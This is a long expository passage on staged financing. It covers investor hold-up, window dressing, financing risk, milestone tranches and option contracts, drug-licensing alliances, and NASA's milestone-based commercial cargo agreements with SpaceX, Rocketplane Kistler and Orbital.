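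An outside investor stops much sooner. The founder can keep the $1 million for private use or, less seriously, avoid the effort of using it well. In the last phase, the founder will do the work only if the expected reward for success is at least $1 million, and the investor needs another $1 million in expectation to recover the investment. The phase must therefore have an expected return of $2 million instead of $1 million, so the belief has to be at least 50%. If the investor must break even on each phase separately, funding ends after at most four phases, even though the project is still worth pursuing.

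The problem is worse in the early phases. If the founder pockets the first $1 million, the investor sees a failure and lowers their belief in the project to 65%. The founder knows that nothing was tried, so the founder's belief stays at 70%. The founder has only delayed the chance of success and can do the work later with the investor's next payment. The more phases the investor promises to fund, the more attractive it is to pocket the money now, and the more the investor must pay the founder for success to get the work done without delay.

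Bergemann and Hege's solution is a long-term contract in which the investor earns more in the early phases, when the odds of success are good, and in return accepts expected losses in the late ones. A founder who looks for the best offer in each phase can't achieve the same result, because no new investor would join just to take the late losses. Monitoring and the right to replace the founder can extend funding further.

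This arrangement depends on the investor keeping a promise to lose money later, and Bergemann and Hege leave renegotiation out of the model. An investor who has already collected the early profits has a strong incentive to use the option to abandon instead. Bergemann and Hege's later paper, *The Financing of Innovation*, finds that funding ends too early even when the investor can see how the founder uses the money, so better monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem.

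### Making a company look good at the gate

Founders who fear being shut down may turn to window dressing. A software company might sign up customers at a loss just before a round, or spend months on a demonstration that it will have to throw away. Cornelli and Yosha studied this behaviour in a 2003 model of staged financing. Bienz and Hirsch point out that it is most likely in companies where information is soft, meaning hard for an outsider to check, and that staging should be most useful for these same companies.

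Cornelli and Yosha propose using convertible debt to discourage founders from exaggerating their results. Suppose the investor has lent the company $4 million and may convert the loan into 40% of the shares. If the company is later sold for $30 million, the founder keeps $26 million if the investor has not converted the loan, but only $18 million if the investor has. Exaggerating the results makes a shutdown less likely but conversion more likely, and conversion would cost the founder $8 million in this sale.

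This remedy works best for a founder who expects to succeed. If the company will be worth nothing, 60% of it is worth the same as all of it, so the founder loses nothing by exaggerating to gain another year. The remedy is therefore weakest in the companies the investor most wants to stop funding.

The timing of conversion also matters. The contract in Cornelli and Yosha's model resembles a convertible loan with a deadline, so the investor must decide at the interim review whether to convert. The preferred shares that venture capitalists normally buy convert when the company is sold or goes public. Investors who hold them can wait until then, so these shares do much less to discourage window dressing at the review.

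### When the investor dictates the price

Hold-up can also work in the investor's favour when the next round is due.

The founder in the earlier example held 60% of a company worth $20 million, needed $5 million, and ended up with 48% after a competitive round. If the existing investor were instead the only possible source of money and insisted on valuing the company at $5 million, the investor's $5 million would buy half the company and leave the founder with 30%.

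Founders who expect a hold-up in that round work less from the start. Suppose some extra work would add $1 million to the company's final value but demand time and strain that the founder values at $400,000. A founder who expects to own 48% of the company would gain $480,000 and do the work, but one who expects to own 30% would gain only $300,000 and would not. As a result, the investor ends up with a larger share of a less valuable company.

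Fluck and colleagues built a model to compare this loss with the value of being able to stop. A company needs money at the start and again at a midpoint, and if it survives, its owners sell it at the end. Its value depends on luck and on how hard the founder works in both periods. The equations have no simple general solution, so they solved them numerically for a wide range of costs, risks and payoffs from effort.

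| Who provides the second payment | Who decides whether to continue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The first investor, on terms that the investor sets | The investor | The founder expects a bad deal and works less |
| The first investor, who has committed all the money at the start | The founder | The founder usually continues even when the odds are poor |
| The first investor and new investors, at a competitive price | The investors | The new investors may know too little about the company |

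In many cases, both the investor and the founder were better off if the investor gave up the option to abandon the company and paid everything at the start. Letting a few hopeless companies continue did less harm than discouraging all the founders. Because the founder's effort also responded to the terms, more variance in outcomes sometimes increased the loss from keeping the option and sometimes reduced it. In Roberts and Weitzman's rule, by contrast, wide variance favors keeping the option.

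Staging with a competitive second round always produced more value than paying everything upfront. The first investor ended up with a smaller share but still gained, because the founder worked harder. Replacing shares with loans did not solve the problem, because an investor with no competitors can demand a high interest rate as easily as a low share price.

Such competition is harder to arrange in practice because new investors depend on the first investor for information, and that investor benefits from a high price. In an earlier model by Admati and Pfleiderer, the first investor could remove this conflict by buying the same fraction of every round, which makes the price irrelevant to that investor. Fluck and colleagues found that this fails when the founder's effort matters. A higher price leaves the founder with a more valuable stake, so the founder works harder and the first investor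 shares the gain. The first investor still has a reason to overstate the company's value. Requiring the first investor to buy a larger fraction when reporting a higher value solved the problem in some cases, but not all.

Fluck and colleagues' proposal also conflicts with Bergemann and Hege's result. Bergemann and Hege want a lasting relationship in which the investor can make up for late losses with early profits, while Fluck and colleagues want outsiders to set the price. A contract could combine the two, for instance by committing the first investor to fund part of each later round while others set the price, but neither model includes that arrangement.

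New investors may also help limit escalation, since bringing in a new decision maker worked best in the earlier experiments. A fund that keeps little money in reserve has to ask new investors to join.

Real investors may exploit founders less than the model allows. Broughman and Fried examined 90 later rounds at 45 Silicon Valley companies that were sold in 2003 and 2004. Rounds that existing investors financed themselves had lower valuations, as the hold-up argument predicts. But those rounds also earned lower returns, which is hard to explain if the investors had forced founders to sell shares cheaply. The investors seem more likely to have been rescuing companies that no one else would finance. The evidence is inconclusive because the sample is small and leaves out companies that closed without a buyer. It also doesn't measure how much less founders worked because they feared a bad deal.

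Roth, a finance researcher then at Stanford, treats the choice between upfront and staged funding as a trade-off between the efficiency of funding a company early and the value of waiting for information. In Roth's model, the founder's optimism also affects the amount of staging, and the effect depends on how precise the interim information is.

### When the next round's money is missing

These models all assume that someone will finance a company worth continuing. In practice, the first investor often can't or won't keep financing it until it makes a profit, and other investors may have stopped investing for reasons unrelated to the company. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf introduced the term "financing risk" to the academic literature for the danger that a sound company fails because it can't raise its next round.

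In the earlier example, where the test costs 2 and the build costs 8, the project with the fallible test was worth 1.47, assuming the principal had the 8 ready. If only half of the companies that pass the test can raise the money for the build, the value falls to −2 + 0.5 × 3.47, or about −0.27. Even with a perfect test, the first phase isn't worth funding unless at least 39% of the companies that pass can raise the next round.

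The risk also grows with each round. A sound company with a 90% chance of raising money in each round has only a 66% chance of surviving four rounds. Shorter rounds limit how much a dishonest founder can waste, but they also make an honest one raise money more often.

Wrongly closing a company can be extremely expensive, because a few successes earn most of the money in venture capital. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites an estimate that 10% of investments produce 85% of the returns. It also reports that the venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and that the stake was worth $4 billion by 2005.

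To see how the supply of money affects startups, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed 12,285 US companies that received their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. By the end of 2010, 27% had gone bankrupt. Companies first funded in "hot" markets, when investors were backing many startups, were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading and had more patents and patent citations. This wider spread of outcomes suggests that investors were taking bigger risks on more novel companies. Carelessness alone should have made the successes worse too.

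Hot markets might also be times when there are more novel ideas to fund. To separate the two explanations, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at money flowing into buyout funds, which buy established companies. Large institutions often decide how much to invest in private companies as a whole, so venture capital also receives more money when buyout funds do well, whatever the quality of the startups. This extra money still led to riskier and more novel investments. The result fits the idea that investors experiment more when they expect others to fund the next round, but the evidence is indirect because the study does not identify sound companies that closed for lack of money.

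*Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation* (Parry, 2025) estimates how common such closures are. In Parry's model, investors pay in stages because founders may hide failure, but a company whose money runs out has to search for new investors and may not find any in time. Parry fitted the model to the funding rounds and outcomes of US startups that first raised early-stage money between 2005 and 2015.

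By this estimate, about 40% of the startups shut down even though continuing was worth the cost, and half of those would have been acquired or gone public with continued funding. Without the difficulties of finding investors and monitoring founders, the share of startups that are acquired or go public would rise from 30% to 50%.

These figures depend heavily on the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a company that closed. Parry infers the reason for closure from the pattern of rounds, and in the main estimate treats all startups as identical when they first receive money. If investors turned some of them down because of weaknesses that the data don't record, the true share of premature closures is lower than 40%. Even 20% would be a large loss to weigh against the savings from stopping bad companies early.

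Founders and investors can protect a company by raising more money at once. During the financial crisis of 2008, Sequoia advised its companies to "raise as much as possible". But a larger round gives a founder more time to hide a failure. Parry estimates that at any given time, 12% of the startups with money left from their last round should already have closed, while 23% of viable startups are looking for money to continue.

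Individual pairs of investors and founders have no reason to fix this, because each pair ignores how its choice affects everyone else. A company that raises enough money for three years stays out of the market longer, which leaves more investors free to consider other companies. Its own investor bears the extra risk of hidden failure but gets none of that benefit.

The burden is heaviest on projects that take a long time to develop and have few potential buyers. They need more rounds, and selling the company in a bad market is harder. Software firms usually have shorter development times and more potential buyers. Parry estimates that without these problems, software and internet companies would make up 53% of US venture-backed startups instead of 61%, and science-based companies would account for most of the difference.

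The stage at which money is scarce matters as well. In Parry's UK data, 33% of startups raised a late-stage round within seven years, compared with 42% in the US, although the funded companies in the two countries were of similar quality. When Parry simulated moving 5% of all UK venture funding from early rounds to late ones, fewer companies received a first round, but 15% more went public.

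## Milestones and options fixed in advance: venture tranches and drug licences

A company that raises money in rounds can meet every target and still run out of cash, or find that the only willing investor wants half the shares. The company and its investors can avoid this by using tranches, which are later payments whose terms they agree on at the start.

In an example from Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), an investor in a $10 million round pays $5 million upfront and the other $5 million only if the company reaches a target, such as $10 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions).

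An investor who promises a tranche gives up part of the option to abandon, because they must pay if the company meets the milestone, whereas an investor in a new round can refuse for any reason. In the first section's worked example, a project that passed the fallible test had a 66% chance of being good, so a build costing 8 had an expected payoff of about 16.5. Suppose a competitor launches a similar product during the test and cuts the payoff of a good project from 25 to 10. The expected payoff falls to about 6.6. An investor negotiating a new round would stop, but one who had promised a tranche would have to pay 8 and expect to lose 1.4.

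The founder gains what the investor gives up. A tranche priced at the original valuation secures the 48% stake that made extra work worthwhile for the founder in the previous section. The company also doesn't have to look for new investors, as long as the first one still has the money.

### How an option contract prevents hold-up

Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, showed that a simple contract can remove hold-up between a buyer and a seller, as long as a court can tell whether the seller delivered. The contract lets the seller choose whether to deliver, and the buyer pays one sum in any case and a further sum on delivery.

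Suppose a part is worth 12 to a buyer. Making it costs the supplier 8, or only 4 if the supplier first spends 3 on preparation. The preparation is worth doing because it saves 4. But without a contract, the two sides bargain after the supplier has spent the 3. If they split the gain equally, a prepared supplier gets half of 12 − 4, which is 4, and an unprepared one gets half of 12 − 8, which is 2. Preparation earns the supplier only 2 more but costs 3, so the supplier skips it.

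Now suppose the contract promises 9 on delivery. The supplier earns 9 − 4 = 5 with preparation and 9 − 8 = 1 without it. The difference of 4 is more than the 3 that preparation costs, so the supplier prepares. The buyer can't force the price down later, because the supplier can deliver the part and collect the 9.

The payment has to be the right size. If it is 6, an unprepared supplier, whose cost is 8, will refuse to deliver. The buyer still wants the part, so it raises the payment to 8, which leaves the supplier no profit. A prepared supplier delivers for 6 and earns 2. Preparation is again worth only 2 to the supplier, who skips it.

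Too high a payment causes the opposite problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the buyer will have no use for the part. Preparation then saves only 2 on average, less than its cost of 3. But a supplier who is owed 9 on delivery can threaten to make the unwanted part anyway. To prevent this, the buyer must pay at least what the supplier would have earned by delivering, which is 5 if the supplier has prepared and 1 if not. The supplier therefore gains 4 from preparing whether or not the buyer needs the part, so it wastefully spends the 3.

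Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki's *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005) set out the general result. If the buyer always pays p₀ and adds k on delivery, and delivery costs the seller c, the seller ends up with

p₀ + max(k − c, 0),

before subtracting the cost of preparing. The buyer gets the rest of the gain from trade. The seller's share doesn't depend on how much the buyer values the part, so the buyer keeps the full benefit of any preparations of its own. The seller invests too little when k is zero and too much when k is very high. If the seller has a single best level of investment for each k, some value in between makes that level exactly right.

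Bienz and Hirsch see milestone financing as closely related to this contract. The founder corresponds to the seller, the milestone to delivery, and the tranche to the extra payment. The comparison holds only if an outsider can check the milestone as easily as a court can check whether a part has arrived. In *Venture Capital Finance*, Repullo and Suarez (2003) similarly find that the parties can fix the investor's share in advance if the facts that decide whether a project should continue are verifiable. If they aren't, the parties sign a contract for the start-up phase and renegotiate it later.

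Standard theory also predicts that contracts will fail when one side's investment directly benefits the other and the two can renegotiate. A founder's work is partly this kind of investment, because it raises the value of the investor's shares. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this case in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. In an earlier version with 490 participants, option contracts significantly improved the incentive to invest compared with no contract. People may therefore respond to such contracts better than the theory predicts, although terms in a laboratory are much clearer than most startup milestones.

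### What advance terms gain and lose

In a 2004 paper that Bienz and Hirsch summarise, Charles Cuny and Eli Talmor compared milestones with rounds. One advantage of milestones they identify is that a contract covering several possible outcomes has to be fair only on average across them, while each new round has to be fair when the parties sign it.

This helps when the two sides disagree about the company's prospects. Suppose a company will be worth $30 million if its product works and $10 million if it doesn't. The founder thinks the chance of success is 80%, which values the company at $26 million today. The investor thinks it is 40%, which values the company at $18 million. They may never agree on a single price, but they agree on what the company will be worth after each outcome, so they can commit to a second payment at a valuation of $30 million if the product works.

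They can also use the price as a reward. They might agree in advance to value the company at $35 million after a success, even if it is then worth only $30 million. In return, the investor gets cheaper shares at the start. No outsider would pay the higher valuation in a new round.

The disadvantage, in Cuny and Talmor's account, is that an investor who promises all the money at the start will want a larger stake then. The founder keeps less and has less reason to work hard, and the problem grows with the total investment. Bienz and Hirsch point out that this applies only if the investor gets the whole stake upfront, which many contracts avoid. In their data, companies financed only through milestones actually expected to need more money than those financed only through rounds, although the difference was no longer significant once they accounted for the company's access to other investors.

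### The conditions investors write

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read contracts from 14 American venture firms, covering 213 investments in 119 companies. Most dated from the late 1990s. In 14.6% of all the financings, and 20.4% of companies' first venture capital financings, the investors held back part of the money until the company met a condition. The 20.4% figure may be an underestimate, because elsewhere the paper classes 34 of the 98 first financings (35%) as staged in advance.

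In those 34 cases, investors committed a median of $6.7 million and typically paid about half at the start. In the other first financings, the median was $3 million. In two financings in the full sample, investors paid only 5% of the promised sum at the start.

Some of the conditions were results, such as reaching a revenue target, completing clinical tests or getting a patent approved. Others were actions, such as hiring a chief executive, buying a particular company or starting to develop new facilities. Actions were the most common, appearing in 8.9% of all financings, followed by financial results in 4.2% and other results in 3.3%.

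Actions are attractive as conditions because they are fairly easy to check, but they give less evidence of whether the project deserves more money. A company can hire an excellent chief executive and still have a product that nobody wants. Tying a tranche to the hire makes sure the company takes a step the investor considers necessary, but it doesn't test the company's prospects the way the payment for a successful trial would.

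Some conditions also left the investor with more freedom than Nöldeke and Schmidt's buyer has. One tranche depended on the board approving a new business plan, which gives whoever controls the board considerable discretion. Investors held a voting majority in 65% of the first financings staged in advance and in 28% of the others. Kaplan and Stromberg offer two explanations. Investors may accept hard-to-verify milestones only if they can decide for themselves whether the company has met them. Or investors may need control because no contract can cover everything, and the milestones protect the founder from abuse of that control. Under the first explanation, a tranche is closer to a separate financing round than its wording suggests.

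The parties renegotiated some right from an earlier contract in about 30% of later financings, and in five cases they waived a funding milestone. Kaplan and Stromberg think these figures are probably too low because their records were incomplete. A milestone can still matter when the parties renegotiate, because it determines what each side can claim if the talks fail.

### Why predictable projects suit milestones

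In the German contracts that Bienz and Hirsch studied, about 70% of the financings with usable information were staged. Of the staged financings, 59% used rounds alone, 17% used milestones alone and 24% used both. Bienz and Hirsch counted a financing as using milestones if at least 20% of the money depended on them.

| Date of financing | Rounds only | Both | Milestones only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1998 | 86% | 7% | 7% |
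| 1998–2000 | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| After 2000 | 47% | 29% | 24% |

The figures for rounds are probably somewhat high, since Bienz and Hirsch couldn't always distinguish a planned further round from one the parties needed because the money ran out.

The choice depended heavily on the company's stage of development. Companies with a finished product and revenue were more likely to use milestones alone, while those just starting to develop a product were more likely to combine milestones with rounds. The early companies' milestones usually concerned the product, such as a working prototype, while more established companies used financial targets, such as minimum sales.

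This makes sense because a team without a prototype can say what the prototype should do, but it can't set a sensible sales target for a product that customers may force it to redesign. So the parties can write the first milestone and leave the terms after that to a later round. A company that already has customers can plan the rest of its development in more detail, so its investors can attach conditions to all the money.

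The companies that can't specify all their milestones in advance are often those that need them most. A young company has little hard evidence to show outsiders, so it depends more on its first investor and is more exposed to hold-up. Combining milestones with financing rounds at least postpones the bargaining until the company has more to show.

Bienz and Hirsch also found that companies with access to other investors were less likely to use milestones alone, which fits the idea that milestones protect founders from hold-up. But when they left out the other investors in the current deal, hardly any significant results remained. The evidence on predictability is stronger.

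Some practitioners would avoid milestones in young companies. *Milestone Based Investing*, a post on the investor's blog AVC, calls it "nutty" to fix the main goals of an early-stage company. Good founders change course as they learn, so either the parties renegotiate the milestones or the founder pursues the wrong goal to get the money. *What Entrepreneurs Need to Know About Milestone Financing*, a lawyer's article in the National Law Review, warns that a milestone tied to essential funding can seriously distract managers and may even kill the company.

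The blog recommends smaller and more frequent rounds instead. These let the company change direction, but they bring back the risks of hold-up and of finding no investor. For a very uncertain project, the better choice depends on whether setting the wrong target or failing to find an investor would do more damage.

### Making a milestone workable

In October 2025 the NVCA, the American venture capital trade association, added terms for tranches to its model contracts. In *Milestone Money*, a commentary on the change, the lawyer Kapen (2025) reports that tranched deals have long been normal in the life sciences and have spread to software and consumer startups. That fits the rise in the German figures, although neither the NVCA nor Kapen counts how many deals now use tranches.

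Kapen's example of a milestone is $2 million in annual recurring revenue by the second quarter of 2026. The parties could still disagree about whether to use revenue under standard accounting rules, one quarter's sales multiplied by four, or cash collected. They must also decide who certifies the figure. Investors often want the milestone met to their own reasonable satisfaction, which gives them a way to refuse. The suggested certifier in the model terms is the board or an outside party, but board certification offers a founder little protection if the investor controls the board.

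Companies usually make formal assurances about their affairs when they sell shares, and a contract may require them to repeat all of these before the second payment. Kapen notes that this gives the investor more chances to walk away, and suggests repeating only the basic assurances, such as those about who owns the shares and the intellectual property.

Narrowly missing a milestone can bring back the hold-up that the tranche was meant to prevent. A company with $1.9 million in revenue on the deadline has no right to the money, may be nearly out of cash, and has to bargain with an investor who knows both facts. The model terms therefore include options such as a partial payment, an extension or a period for renegotiation. These options protect a sound company from a badly timed delay, but they also make it easier for an investor to keep funding a failing one.

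### Drug trials and the option to license

Drug development is better suited to milestones fixed in advance, because the law already divides much of the work into phases. A developer must normally test a drug on people in three phases before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004, *Organizational Scope and Investment*).

| Phase | Typical number of participants | Purpose | Average cost |
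|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fewer than 30 | Test safety | $15.2 million |
| II | Up to a few hundred | Test safety and whether the drug works | $23.5 million |
| III | Up to several thousand | Test the drug on a much larger scale | $86.3 million |

The costs are in 2000 dollars and come from a study of 68 drugs that large companies tested between 1983 and 1994. The amounts are out of date, but they show that a developer who stops at the last gate, after Phase II, avoids 69% of the cost of the three phases.

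Small companies often develop drugs in an alliance with a large company, which helps pay for the trials in exchange for the right to sell the drug if the FDA approves it. The large company may make an upfront payment when the two sign the contract and milestone payments when the drug reaches agreed points. It can instead buy an option to license the drug, which lets it see the results of a trial before deciding whether to take over the drug at a price set in the contract.

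Milestone payments and options to license a drug both fix the price in advance. A milestone payment works like a venture tranche, in that the large company must pay if the small one gets the agreed result. With an option, the large company can decline even after a good trial, for instance because a rival has launched a better drug.

In *Sequential Investments and Options to Own*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1998) analysed a similar arrangement in which two parties invest one after the other. One owns the firm at first, and the other has an option to buy it later at a set price. Nöldeke and Schmidt found that this arrangement gives both parties the right incentives to invest, even if they can renegotiate.

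To see why a set price helps, suppose a small company needs $23.5 million for a Phase II trial. A large company pays it $30 million upfront for the right to license the drug for $80 million after the results. The trial has a 30% chance of a good result, which would make the licence worth $200 million to the large company after Phase III costs. Otherwise the licence is worth nothing. The large company's expected gain is −30 + 0.3 × (200 − 80) = $6 million.

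Setting the licence fee in advance protects both companies. If they had left the fee open, rival bidders might push it up to $180 million after a good result. The large company would therefore expect to lose $24 million and would refuse to pay for the trial. Without rival bidders, the large company might push the fee down to $20 million. The small company would then expect only $6 million from the licence instead of $24 million, and would have less reason to develop the drug carefully.

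An option price fixed in advance works less well when the trial result is ambiguous. If the trial suggests the licence is worth $70 million, the large company won't pay the agreed $80 million. The two sides must then renegotiate or abandon a useful drug. They can write a trial's design and measure of success into a contract years ahead, but the value of a middling result is much harder to predict.

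An option also helps a buyer who knows less about the drug than the seller does, because most of the payment comes after the trial. Such buyers have some reason to worry that companies offer their weaker drugs for licence. *A breath of fresh air*, a 2009 study of drug development, describes the evidence on this as mixed, citing one group that found licensed drugs more likely to succeed and two other studies that suggested the opposite.

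### Small companies that keep weak drugs going

A well-defined trial won't stop a weak drug if the people reading the results want to continue developing it. Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies, which had many drugs, with early-stage companies, which had no drug on the market and often only one or two in development.

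They describe the decision after Phase I with a short formula. Let p be the chance that Phase II succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug by stopping now. Shareholders want to continue if

pX − I ≥ A.

The managers of a company with one drug may also lose their jobs, or the value of years of specialised knowledge, if the drug fails. If continuing is worth an extra b to them, they go ahead when pX − I + b ≥ A. Suppose X is $200 million, I is $23.5 million and A is $5 million. Shareholders want to continue only if the chance of success is at least 14.25%, but if b is $10 million, the managers will continue with a chance as low as 9.25%.

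The results fit this account. The table separates early-stage companies with less than $30 million in cash from those with more.

| | Mature companies | Early-stage, less cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

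The early-stage companies also had worse results in Phase II. On average, tumours shrank in about 6% of their patients, compared with 12% at mature companies. Of the drugs that reached Phase II within two years, the FDA eventually approved 8.5% of those from early-stage companies and 28.6% of those from mature ones.

Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that the early-stage companies were accepting a lower chance of success in return for a larger potential payoff, which might have been reasonable. Their drugs were about as novel as the others, and accounting for market size made no real difference. Those that reached the market had average sales of $108 million in their third year, against $204 million for the mature companies' drugs, although only seven of the early-stage companies' drugs got that far.

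Another possibility is that small companies have less experience and run worse trials. That could explain some of the gap with mature companies, but it doesn't easily explain why small companies with more cash did so much worse than the others.

Still, reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation. If the small companies had started with equally good drugs and let more weak ones through, at least as large a share of their original drugs should have reached Phase III. But 8 of their 96 drugs (8%) did so within these time limits, compared with 22 of 139 (16%) at mature companies. The small companies may have started with weaker drugs or had trouble paying for Phase III. The cash comparison is also observational, and companies that raise a lot of money may differ in other ways.

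Even so, comparing the two groups of small companies provides evidence about withholding money that the escalation experiments did not. Companies that needed outside money for the next trial advanced their drugs about as selectively as mature companies did. Those that could pay for it themselves moved three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II, and only one of the 31 reached Phase III in time. One Phase II trial for each of those 31 drugs, at the average cost, would have cost about $730 million in total.

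An alliance with a large company didn't solve the problem. About 62% of the early-stage companies' drugs had such a partner during Phase I, but they were about as likely to advance as the drugs without one. In a related study, Guedj found that large companies were also more likely to move a drug into Phase II when developing it with a small partner than when developing it alone.

The timing of milestone payments could be one reason, although Guedj and Scharfstein don't test this. In the example above, suppose a partner pays the small company $10 million when Phase II starts. The managers would then go ahead with a chance of success as low as 4.25%. A payment for a good result in Phase II would be safer, because the company would earn nothing by starting a hopeless trial.

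Venture capitalists might not stop these drugs either. Guedj and Scharfstein left private companies out of their sample, but they point out that a young venture firm may want to take a company public quickly to build its own reputation. If having a drug in a later phase makes going public easier, the venture firm also gains from continuing development.

A senior manager at a mature company who stops one drug can spend the money on another, but managers at a company with a single drug can't, so their contract would have to make stopping worthwhile in some other way. In the example, paying them $10 million to stop after Phase I would cancel out their private benefit from continuing and raise their threshold back to 14.25%. But it would also reward them for starting trials of drugs they already expected to abandon. An option to license avoids that payment by giving the decision to a company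 with other drugs to choose from. This works only at the gate where the option falls due. If the option begins after Phase II, the small company still decides whether to run Phase II.

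## NASA's commercial cargo programme: fixed payments for demonstrated milestones

An investor who releases a tranche usually pays for future work and loses the money if the work fails. A payer can avoid that loss by paying only for phases the company has finished. NASA tried this between 2006 and 2013 in its Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme, which helped private companies develop rockets and spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

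NASA needed new cargo vehicles because it planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010. Michael Griffin, then its head, set aside $500 million over five years for the programme. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's own history of the programme, reports that many NASA engineers saw the effort as a side bet. The money was far too little to develop several spacecraft, so the companies had to find the rest themselves.

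### How the agreements worked

NASA used a flexible legal form called a Space Act Agreement instead of a purchase contract. The agency described the result it wanted, such as delivering a certain weight of cargo to orbit each year, and left the design to the companies, which kept nearly all the rights to their technology.

Each agreement listed milestones, roughly one per quarter, each with a date, success criteria and a fixed payment. NASA paid only when the company met a milestone, so the company had to finance each phase in advance and cover any overruns. If a phase failed, the company and its investors bore the loss.

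For a major design review, NASA engineers read the company's documents and filed written concerns, as many as 600 for a single review. A NASA project executive approved the important ones, and the company had to address them. The company chaired the review meeting, but NASA decided whether the company had earned the payment. Under the SpaceX agreement that NASA (2015) published, an official had to confirm in writing that the company had completed the milestone, and payment was normally due within 30 days of the invoice. Hackler reports that NASA often paid within three days of approving the milestone.

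NASA gave up some of its option to abandon, much as an investor does by promising a tranche. The government can usually end a contract whenever it likes, but here NASA could do so only if the company agreed or failed to perform, or if something outside NASA's control intervened, such as Congress refusing the money. Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed the programme, wrote in a 2010 paper reprinted in the history that companies found this protection valuable when looking for investors. Congress still had to provide the money each year, and NASA capped its liability to Rocketplane Kistler, one of the first two companies it chose, at the funds it had formally committed.

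### What SpaceX had to achieve

SpaceX, then a four-year-old company with fewer than 100 employees, signed its agreement in August 2006. It could earn $278 million from 22 milestones in four groups.

| Type of milestone | Examples | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Reviews of requirements, preliminary designs and final designs | Whether experts thought the plans would work |
| Financing | Three rounds of private money | Whether other people would risk their own money |
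| Test | Engine firings, parachute drops, a trial of loading cargo | Whether individual parts worked |
| Flight | Three demonstration missions, the last one delivering cargo to the station | Whether the whole system worked |

The early payments were for documents and financing. Under the original schedule, NASA would pay $5 million for a review of the first mission's requirements, $18.1 million for its preliminary design, $10 million for the first financing round and $31.1 million for a review of the second mission's requirements. All four payments were due by March 2007, seven months after the signing. Together they came to about $64 million, or 23% of the agreement's total value.

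So NASA could pay a lot "on achievement" before anything flew. The criterion for passing a requirements review was completing it successfully, and an appendix defined what the review had to contain. Passing therefore depended much more on the reviewers' judgement than a milestone such as reaching orbit would. But a small company can't wait three years for its first payment. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, recalled struggling to keep the staff paid while looking for investors and customers.

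Even a milestone for physical work could be ambiguous. Orbital Sciences, which joined the programme later, was to be paid when it had assembled the first stage of its rocket. It then changed the order of assembly and began attaching parts of the second stage before the first was complete. Taking the rocket apart to satisfy the wording would have been absurd, so NASA inspected the partly built stages, checked the paperwork for the missing parts and accepted the milestone.

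This flexibility could save a company money. SpaceX asked to combine its second and third missions, and NASA agreed after months of negotiation. One flight in May 2012 met the objectives of both, and SpaceX still received the full payment. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, NASA would have kept the savings from the cancelled flight, but it had agreed to pay for results.

### The company that couldn't raise the money

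Rocketplane Kistler signed a $207 million agreement on the same day as SpaceX. Its reusable rocket, the K-1, was unusually far along in development, with about 75% of the hardware and 85% of the design finished by 2004. But the business had already been through bankruptcy, with more than $600 million in debts.

NASA knew that financing was Rocketplane Kistler's weakness. The other candidate for the second agreement, SpaceDev, had sounder finances but a riskier design, and the officials advising on the choice were evenly split. One argument for Rocketplane Kistler was that NASA could test its financing early and cheaply by requiring it to raise private money before the larger payments began. Roberts and Weitzman's rule also favours running such a test before making the larger payments.

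The company delivered its project plan and passed its requirements review on time, but raised its first $40 million a month late. Its bankers then advised it to seek all the remaining money at once. NASA agreed to replace two later financing milestones, of $120 million and $256 million, with one of $500 million due in May 2007. In May, NASA extended the deadline to July. By then the company had $300 million, including $200 million that a Canadian pension fund was willing to invest. NASA gave notice in September and ended the agreement in October.

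An extension like this would be dangerous in an ordinary venture investment, because the company would go on spending the investor's cash. Here it delayed NASA but required no extra milestone payments. In total, NASA lost the $32.1 million it had paid for the first three milestones, about 16% of the agreed sum. In return it had received a plan, a review and evidence that some investors were interested.

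NASA got little else back. It kept the right to use the technical information from those reviews but has never done so, and most of the hardware was scrapped. The remaining assets sold for $25,000 at an auction in 2011. In Neher's account of staged financing, early work protects an investor if somebody else can use it, so half-built parts of an unusual rocket gave NASA little protection.

NASA may also have rejected a sound project by applying the financing test. Rocketplane Kistler said investors stayed away because NASA wouldn't promise to buy its flights. During the search, NASA had also extended a contract with Russia's space agency by $719 million and suggested that it might order only three cargo missions from American companies. The US mortgage crisis then disrupted the financial markets. Any of these could have stopped a good company from raising half a billion dollars, although SpaceX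 did raise the money it needed.

Lindenmoyer accepted part of the complaint and concluded that NASA shouldn't expect companies to raise money from financial markets unless it is willing to commit to buying their services. But if NASA promises to buy flights before a vehicle works, it takes back some of the risk that it had passed to investors through milestone payments.

### Using the money again

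NASA opened a new competition four days after ending the agreement. It kept some of the unspent money to run the programme and offered the remaining $170 million to a new partner. Rocketplane Kistler filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency, arguing that NASA should have used a purchase contract. The GAO rejected the protest in January 2008, and Orbital signed an agreement with NASA in February.

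This time NASA gave more weight to financial strength. Orbital, an established maker of small rockets and satellites, could pay its share from its own funds, so its agreement had no financing milestones. This avoided the financing problem that had caused Rocketplane Kistler to fail, but it favoured a company that already had money.

| | SpaceX | Rocketplane Kistler | Orbital Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
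| Agreement signed | August 2006 | August 2006 | February 2008 |
| Original maximum from NASA | $278 million | $207 million | $170 million |
| Added in 2011 | $118 million | None | $118 million |
| Final payments from NASA | $396 million | $32.1 million | $288 million |
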